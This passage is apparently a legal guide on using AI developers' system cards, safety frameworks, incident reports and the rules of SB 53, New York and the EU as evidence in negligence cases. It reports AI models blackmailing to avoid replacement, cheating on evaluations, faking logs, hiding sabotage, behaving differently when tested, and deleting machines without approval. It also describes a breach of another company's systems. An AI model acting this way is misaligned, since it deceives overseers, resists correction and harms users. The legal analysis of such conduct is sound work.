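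Some outside evaluators publish their own reports, but the developer usually controls what they can examine. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an internal hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI allowed an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

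Those are some of the main questions in a negligence case. If the evaluators' report contains no criticism of OpenAI on them, that is no evidence that OpenAI did well. A lawyer should ask for both the report and the agreement that set the limits.

### Safety frameworks and periodic risk reports

A safety framework sets out the severe risks a developer expects, the thresholds that would trigger action and the safeguards it would then need. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine define dangerous capability levels and only eight give conditions for halting development.

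Frameworks seldom contain results for a particular model, and they leave much to the company's judgement. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to release a highly capable model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If the company publishes its reasoning for such a judgement at all, it will be in the system card or a risk report.

Companies also change their frameworks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit critical of the industry, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. A lawyer therefore needs the version in force when the developer acted, and preferably the one before it.

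Periodic risk reports are newer and less common. A system card describes a model at its release, whereas a periodic report can assess several models at a later date, including ones the company uses only internally. Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In February 2026 it committed to a risk report every three to six months. A developer may learn a lot about a model between its release and an injury, and these reports help document what it learned. However, they mostly concern catastrophic risks, and companies may redact the public versions.

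### Incident reports and securities filings

An incident report usually gives a timeline, a technical cause and a list of fixes. The developer writes it after the event, often knowing that regulators and litigants will read it, and tends to leave out what managers said to each other at the time. The victim may also publish an account. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible, so the two companies' accounts are separate sources for the dates.

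Listed companies must describe the main risks to their business in an annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and must report material changes every quarter. A private developer doesn't have to file such reports until it offers shares to the public. The warnings protect the company against lawsuits from investors, so lawyers draft them broadly. Microsoft correctly warned in its 2018 annual report that AI algorithms may be flawed, but the patient's family would learn almost nothing about scheduling from that warning.

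A filing is more useful when it describes an event as possible after it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Investors alleged that senior executives read an internal memo about the bug and decided to keep it quiet, while the quarterly filings of Google's parent, Alphabet, reported no material change in its risks. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the investors' main claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. A lawyer can likewise compare the dates of an AI developer's filings with the dates of its internal test results.

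### California's SB 53

Until 2026, American developers published most of their safety documents voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the statute as enacted. The act applies to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

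A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification could be valuable evidence because it is a dated record of the company's reasons for strengthening or weakening a safeguard.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version gives little beyond product details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

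Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. A plaintiff can use the descriptions as a list of what to request in discovery, and the five-year rule gives some assurance that the unredacted text still exists.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of document that the public does not. Large developers send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to it within 15 days of discovery. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the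 state's public-records law, though the exemption covers requests to the state and does not mention the developer's own copies. From January 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. An injured person can still use the documents in a negligence claim, because the statute leaves duties under other laws in place. The legislature wrote in its opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Plaintiffs' lawyers will probably quote that sentence, though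 it doesn't create a right to sue.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, imposes no duties on developers until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk explains that it follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same kinds of published document. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the Department of Financial Services, which also receives their summaries on internal use. The Act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue under it. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* include the same sentence about due care.

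Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that large developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law starts to take effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor's file would give a later plaintiff a dated, outside assessment of whether the company followed its safety framework.

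The EU's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

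A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to give the AI Office their safety framework and, for each model, a report that justifies releasing it. They must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so these documents should show what the company thought the next level of danger would be. The public may see only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

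| Law | In force | Public | Sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework; transparency report | Summaries on internal use; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Framework; transparency report | Summaries on internal use; incident reports within 72 hours; statements of ownership |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 August 2025, enforced from 2 August 2026 | Summary of training data; under the code, some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Technical documentation on request; serious-incident reports; under the code, frameworks and model reports |

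Anyone relying on the state laws should check whether they have been overridden or amended. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws, and OpenAI has asked for changes to California's SB 53.

### Injuries too small to count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. If the hospital agent's developer found a fault that could kill heart patients one at a time, SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone. The law's ban on misleading statements would cover a false claim about the fault only if the claim also concerned the developer's framework.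 Consumer-protection law might cover other false claims about it.

Most injuries that lead to lawsuits are of this smaller kind. SB 53 doesn't require the parts of a system card that matter most to those plaintiffs, such as OpenAI's results on medical questions or mental health. If a card doesn't mention an ordinary danger, the developer may have found nothing, not looked, or decided not to publish its results, and readers can't tell which from the card alone.

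### Late and missing cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

SB 53 now requires the transparency report at or before release, but companies could still dispute whether a particular release needs one. A company may call a release a preview. Under the statute, giving outsiders access doesn't count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but that purpose would be hard to claim for a preview open to millions of customers. A company may also say that an update is too small to need a new report, and SB 53 lets large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.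 Finally, a capable model may fall below the statute's computing threshold.

A company may have tested a model without publishing a system card, and a late card may report tests that the company finished before release. A lawyer should ask for the results that would have gone into a missing card, and for any messages about why the company delayed or skipped publication.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how well companies are obeying the new law, SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying.

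### Models that never leave the company

A developer that uses a new model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report on it. Its framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, but the developer sends its assessments of those risks to the state in confidence. The public may therefore learn nothing about the developer's most capable model until months after its staff began using it.

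The EU has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the duty to report serious incidents applies once a company places a model on the market. OpenAI said that the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was an unreleased internal research model. But KQED reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model described in the July system card, also took part, so the intrusion is not a clear example of the gap.

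### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion

Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Nobody has reported any death or injury, or damage on that scale, from the intrusion.

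The remaining category, which requires no injury, is harder to dismiss. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the only category with an exclusion for evaluations, and the exclusion covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

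Mission Local reports that METR later found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. If it was deception, OpenAI had to file a report only if the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that stealing the answers to a test is very different from killing 50 people. The state could answer that the statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control. Snow's remark doesn't settle the question, because he spoke before METR published its findings in late August. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the intrusion.

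For a plaintiff, the lack of a state report is therefore weak evidence about how seriously OpenAI took the incident. A company can know about a serious event and have no duty to report it. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover incidents, disclosed later, in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems without permission.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its requests included stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, according to Fortune (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

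## Deciding what a test result shows the developer knew

A lawyer using system cards and risk reports has to work out what each finding shows the developer knew. Every AI developer knows that its models can fail in some way, so the findings that matter most are those about the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered.

Suppose that in August 2026 a hospital asks a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three old virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. The agent can't find them, so it deletes three others instead, including one that holds patients' allergy records. That night a doctor gives penicillin to an allergic patient, who dies. The injury is invented, but the table lists real evidence the family could use, from most general to most specific. All of it except the executive's warning comes from the GPT-5.6 system card that OpenAI published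 in July.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it proves about the wiped records |
|---|---|---|
| An executive's warning of catastrophe | In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would probably end the world | Almost nothing |
| A named risk category | The card has a section on accidental destruction of data | OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm |
| A measured capability | Sol fixed some software bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days | Sol can make large changes to a computer system, for good or ill |
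| Misbehaviour in a test | Sol scored 0.83 out of 1 for not overwriting users' data, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5 | Sol sometimes destroys data that it should leave alone |
| A similar event in real use | Sol ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that a user inside OpenAI had not named | OpenAI knew of almost exactly this failure |

The named risk category probably settles foreseeability for duty and proximate cause. Breach is harder to prove, and the incident inside OpenAI helps the family most on that element. The user had authorised Sol to delete three machines, and when Sol couldn't find them, it substituted three others without asking. That account shows an obvious precaution, which is to make the agent stop and ask.

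OpenAI could argue that one incident doesn't establish a rate, and that it had warned the hospital, since the card advises users to supervise the agent's work, particularly on long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* objects to that advice because users who can't follow what the agent is doing probably won't catch a mistake until the damage is done, and because the selling point of capable agents is that they don't need supervision.

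A specific finding helps show what the developer knew only if it concerns the kind of harm that occurred. If a terrorist had used Sol to make a pathogen, the finding about wiped machines would be irrelevant, and even an executive's general warning about biological attacks would be better evidence.

### What executives' warnings can prove

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, relying heavily on warnings of catastrophe. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want a court order to stop the companies from further developing products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. The plaintiffs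 don't seek damages for an injury, so they don't have to prove negligence. No court has ruled on their allegations.

The companies' knowledge is still central to the suit. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of "knowingly" creating technology that poses catastrophic risks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know their systems don't consistently do what was intended, and know of no reliable method to control them.

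For support, the plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 prediction and similar remarks by Elon Musk of SpaceX. They add that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of the future of AI going "really, really badly". They also say that Anthropic told investors, in a securities filing from the week of the lawsuit, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

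In a negligence case about wiped hospital records, these statements would prove very little. Amodei's 25% covers the whole future of AI, so it isn't the probability that Learned Hand's formula needs, which is the probability of harm from one company's release of one model. Altman was speaking seven years before ChatGPT came out. Both men were also giving opinions, and Lord Mance in *Baker* thought opinions a weaker basis for liability than new facts that only the company had.

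The warnings would matter more if the injury were the kind of catastrophe the executives described. A developer whose chief executive had warned of a large-scale biological attack could hardly argue that such an attack was unimaginable, or that it had no reason to test for the danger. The warnings would also be evidence of how large a loss the company thought possible, even if they were weak evidence of its probability.

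The allegation that the companies can't control their systems needs more support than a quotation about not understanding them. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding as an inability to exercise meaningful control. Nobody can predict with certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and society allows them because people can assess and limit the risks. So a court would need evidence about how well the controls on AI models work.

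The plaintiffs have better evidence in the incidents they describe. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) notes that they cite documented cyberattacks by AI systems as well as the companies' own warnings. These incidents bear directly on two of the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026): deploying systems that hack other people's computers and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

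Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports that Anthropic itself disclosed that Claude had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. If Claude sends another false tip next year and officers injure the person it names, that person's lawyer could use the disclosure to prove that Anthropic knew Claude might do this, without needing Amodei's forecast. The two sides would then argue about what Anthropic did between the two tips.

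### Whether a model can do harm and whether it will

Some tests of AI models measure whether a model can do something harmful, while others measure whether it tends to. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the testers ask the model to do something harmful and see whether it succeeds. Success shows that the model has the ability, but not whether it would do the same thing unasked. To measure a tendency, the testers give the model an ordinary task, or put it in a tempting situation, and see whether it misbehaves without being asked.

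The test results that matter depend on how the injury happened. If a criminal used the model to plan an attack, the victim needs evidence that the developer knew that the model could help and that its safeguards were weak. If the model caused harm while doing its ordinary job, the victim needs evidence that the developer knew the model tended to behave that way. Everyone knows that a coding agent can delete files, so the dead patient's family must show that OpenAI knew Sol sometimes deleted the wrong ones.

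Measurements of a model's tendencies depend heavily on the situations testers choose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage when Sol started the work from scratch. When the institute placed Sol in tasks where sabotage had already begun, Sol actively continued it in about 1% of runs. OpenAI reports that in 76% of those cases, Sol discussed the sabotage in its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers) but did not disclose it to the user. A lawyer who quoted only one of these tests could make Sol look more or less trustworthy than the results together suggest.

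### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the best-known test of a model in a contrived situation. The testers placed Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

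Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic reports, in a passage of the system card quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, that the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

This doesn't mean that 84% of offices using Opus 4 should expect blackmail. To estimate the danger in real use, we need to know how often the situation comes up as well:

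rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

The test measured only how often the model attempted blackmail in the test scenario, not how often that scenario would arise in use. Suppose an office assistant handles 50 million email sessions a year, and one in 10 million contains both a plan to replace the assistant and a secret about the person responsible. At an 84% rate, those five sessions would produce about four blackmail attempts a year. The true number could be lower, because few customers would tell an office assistant to think about its long-term goals. It could rise if companies let agents read more of their email.

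Anthropic therefore had actual knowledge from May 2025 that Opus 4 might use private information against someone without being asked to. If a real office assistant running on Opus 4 did this, Anthropic couldn't call that kind of harm unforeseeable. Neither could another company that had built the assistant, since the system card was public. To prove breach, the victim would still need evidence that similar situations were common enough to justify a precaution, or that the precaution imposed very little burden. Requiring a person to approve the agent's outgoing emails might be a small burden in some offices but defeat the purpose of the agent in others.

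A card can also record that the developer found a fault and dealt with it. Fortune (2025) reports that early versions of Opus 4 complied with dangerous requests when given harmful system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and that Anthropic later mitigated the problem. Such an entry proves that Anthropic knew about the fault but is also evidence of care. The plaintiff would have to show that the remedy was inadequate and that Anthropic should have realised this.

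### When a remedy became known

Proving that a developer knew of a danger is of limited use to a plaintiff if nobody knew how to reduce it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports that training an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training models on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

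Someone injured in 2025 can't use the paper to show that Anthropic knew of this remedy at the time, though internal records might show that it had the results well before it published them. Someone injured by a model that Anthropic trained after May 2026 can ask whether it used the method and, if not, why. That question is harder to put to Anthropic's competitors because, although they could have read the paper, Choi wouldn't expect them to keep up with research this new. Everyone could already take simpler precautions before the paper appeared, such as restricting what the agent may send.

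The paper also weakens a possible defence, in which a developer that found blackmail in a test tells the court it fixed the fault by training the model on blackmail scenarios until it passed. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on cases like those in the test, scores on that test improved but results on separate audits did not. Since May 2026, Anthropic at least has had reason to know that a pass after such training may be very weak evidence that the fault is fixed.

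### Treating a model as dangerous because nobody can rule it out

OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Its safety framework uses that label for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The evidence behind the label is the models' scores on four sets of written questions about laboratory work, which OpenAI compared with baselines based on human experts' performance. A plaintiff's lawyer might present the label as an admission that the models can give such help, which goes further than this evidence.

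| Subject of the questions | Mark based on experts | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that have gone wrong | 31% | 55.5% |
| Errors in commonly published lab procedures | 54% | 43.5% |
| Obscure practical knowledge about creating biological threats | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The models beat the experts' mark on three of the four sets. OpenAI warned that two of the sets may be "saturated", meaning they no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. It concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the models as High, but that studies of people working in real laboratories might change its mind.

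This is a precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as having reached a risk threshold because it can't rule that out. The label is good evidence of notice. It shows that OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm and thought the possibility serious enough to require safeguards, so a victim could then ask whether the safeguards were adequate. It doesn't prove that OpenAI knew the models would turn novices into competent weapon-makers, or show how likely that was.

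Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for known weapons rather than new ones. A lawyer reading the model's system card (September 2026) should look for the test results behind that classification and any sentence about what Anthropic could not exclude.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A model may therefore do well on written questions about laboratory work without making a beginner noticeably better at doing it.

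The trial doesn't show that the later classifications were wrong. A trial of 153 people can miss a modest benefit, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 are newer and more capable than the models the novices used. The trial also can't prove what a developer knew in mid-2025, because the results came out in February 2026. But the developer of a mid-2025 model could use it to dispute causation. The rule against hindsight doesn't apply to that question, so a court can use the best science available when it hears the case to decide whether the model's help made a difference.

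### Low rates and large numbers

To forecast disallowed content, OpenAI had Sol write new final replies to old GPT-5.5 conversations, and an automatic grader labelled the replies. OpenAI predicted that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of model replies.

A forecast rate of 0.02% is one reply in 5,000, or 200,000 disallowed responses over a hypothetical billion turns. When OpenAI checked the method against GPT-5.5's real conversations, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the errors tended to be larger for rarer kinds of content. An error of 1.2 would put the number between about 167,000 and 240,000, which makes no difference to whether OpenAI knew that such responses would occur.

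OpenAI couldn't know who would receive them, and it didn't need to. A drinks company that knows one bottle in 5,000 will burst knows that some of its customers will get hurt, even though it can't name them.

The forecast doesn't prove breach. "Disallowed" means that a reply breaks OpenAI's policy, and most such replies probably injure nobody. If one in 20,000 of them contributed to a serious injury, the billion turns would produce ten such injuries. OpenAI would also stress that the expected number of disallowed replies had fallen by about 100,000 since GPT-5.5. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, argues that the best rate of breaking such policies isn't zero, because a model that only protects its developer will fail people who need help. To prove breach, the plaintiff would have to identify a further precaution and show that it was worth taking.

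Other numbers in the same card look much worse. OpenAI also tested its models in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad replies. Sol scored 0.856 on self-harm, so about 14% of its messages broke the rules. OpenAI deliberately made these conversations difficult and cautioned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A lawyer would therefore mislead a jury by saying that ChatGPT mishandles self-harm 14% of the time. But if the plaintiff had spent weeks in conversations like the simulated ones, the 14% might describe that person's risk better than an average over all users. It would then matter whether OpenAI could recognise such conversations while they were happening.

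The card is also evidence about the older model. On the simulated mental-health conversations, Sol scored 0.991 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.820. Someone harmed by GPT-5.5 in August 2026 could ask why OpenAI still offered it after seeing that comparison. OpenAI could reply that its forecasts for ordinary conversations show a much smaller gap. It might add that thezvi could not recall any complaints that GPT-5.5 had unusual problems with mental-health questions.

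OpenAI used a similar method to forecast misaligned behaviour in coding work, using tasks from its own staff. It rated the severity of each case from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. The rate for Sol was about 0.25%, which Transformer gives as one task in 400. OpenAI calls the rate low, but thezvi says it's "not that low" and possibly an underestimate, because users don't always find out what happened.

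Negligence law has no rate below which a danger stops counting. If the hospital in the opening example gives its agent 20 coding tasks a day, a rate of one in 400 would mean about 18 serious oversteps a year. The hospital's true rate might be much lower, because OpenAI cautions that its internal work differs from outside use, and it often runs Sol at the highest reasoning settings, which it suspects contribute to the problem. Even at a tenth of the rate, the hospital should expect one or two serious oversteps a year, and making the agent ask before it wipes a machine takes very little effort.

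### Why a clean result may not show that a model is safe

A developer will point to the tests in which nothing went wrong. Those tests are good evidence that it took care if a reasonable developer would have relied on them. But if the developer's own documents give reasons to doubt such results, it can't claim to be unaware of those reasons.

OpenAI describes the results of all its dangerous-capability evaluations as a lower bound on what the models can do, since better prompting or extra training might bring out more. So if Sol fails at a harmful task, OpenAI has learned that Sol failed under those conditions, and has acknowledged that someone else might get it to succeed.

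Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI calls reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat an answer "metagaming". It warns that good behaviour during metagaming may not reflect the model's real tendencies, and compares such results to scores on an exam whose questions the model saw during training. In the sabotage tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that Sol showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of runs that started from scratch and 9% of runs where sabotage had already begun. Partly for this reason, the institute advised caution about its own reassuring results.

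A model that never mentions the test may still have noticed it. According to Transformer, the evaluator Apollo Research found that Sol said it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may be worse at spotting tests, or it may spot them without saying so. OpenAI, by contrast, measured slightly more metagaming in Sol than in GPT-5.5 across a set of alignment tests. It found very little metagaming when it replayed real conversations, presumably because these don't look like tests. That is a reason to give the forecasts from real conversations more weight than a clean result in an artificial scenario.

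Even published figures can be wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4 card's results for a test involving impossible coding tasks. It had published the right numbers a month earlier, in a document about a later model. If Anthropic honestly believed the wrong figures until then, they are evidence of its actual knowledge in May. The plaintiff would have to argue that a careful developer would have caught the mistake, and would want the original test logs.

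Sometimes the testers can't settle on a figure at all. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

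| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI therefore couldn't cite the 11.3-hour figure as proof that Sol was incapable of longer tasks, but it could cite METR's overall judgement that Sol's abilities on software and research tasks were not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR based that judgement on other benchmark scores and the general trend.

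The cheating may be more useful to a plaintiff than the time horizon. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve METR's post before METR published it on 26 June 2026, so OpenAI can hardly deny knowing about the findings. The approval requirement also limits what readers can infer from the post's omissions. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information.

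METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported so much bad behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If OpenAI's next model passes the same tests with hardly a fault, OpenAI will have had notice since June 2026 that the improvement might not be real, and a court could reasonably ask what it did to check.

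## Using a safety framework as evidence of foreseen risks and precautions

A safety framework shows how a developer had decided to respond to test results, often months before the injury. A lawyer can use it to prove that the developer foresaw a category of risk, which helps establish duty and proximate cause. The lawyer can also use it to prove that the developer thought certain safeguards feasible, which is relevant to the burden of precautions in Learned Hand's formula. If the developer broke a rule it had set itself in the framework, that helps establish breach.

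### OpenAI's framework, clause by clause

OpenAI works under two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets SB 53 and the EU code of practice. A lawyer needs both, because OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" when the newer document was published.

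Suppose a criminal with little training uses an OpenAI model to break into a hospital's network, and a patient dies while staff are locked out of the records. These are the relevant clauses of the newer framework.

| Clause | What OpenAI wrote | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Models may enable large cyberattacks by making them easier for malicious actors | OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm | How likely it was |
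| Threshold | At Tier 2 of three, a model substantially helps small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | OpenAI knew which ability would make the danger serious | Whether this model had it |
| Safeguards | OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further measures sufficiently reduce it | OpenAI accepted that it could withhold a model | Which measures, and how much risk is acceptable |
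| Decision | OpenAI records why the risk is acceptable, drawing on advice from its Safety Advisory Group | A dated record of the reasoning should exist | What the record contains |

A plaintiff in a negligence case could cite the framework's definition of its risks as "foreseeable and material" as an admission. OpenAI could reply that it was copying legal definitions, since SB 53 uses the same phrase and the EU code supplies the risk categories. The Preparedness Framework is better evidence of foresight because OpenAI chose to include cybersecurity in it before either law required a framework. OpenAI might also argue that it had mass casualties in mind, not harm to one patient. That argument should fail because a defendant has to foresee the kind of harm but not its extent.

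The threshold clause proves little without a test result. OpenAI has supplied a dated result for one forthcoming model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Because this classification is precautionary, it proves that OpenAI had notice of the possible capabilities, not that Astra had them. The classification also has consequences under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards for critical capabilities even during development.

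The safeguards clause is the least useful to a plaintiff. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures without naming them, so it is hard to show that the company broke the promise or thought any particular measure was practical.

The decision clause is useful because OpenAI's written justification must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop being valid. If the hospital attack happened under one of those conditions, the document would be excellent evidence of notice. If OpenAI never wrote the justification, it broke its own rule. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group only advises, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

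### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, is more specific about safeguards. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve several existing protections, including classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Because Anthropic already uses these protections, it could hardly call them impractical. A plaintiff suing another developer could also cite them to show what was possible, though a smaller company might not be able to afford them.

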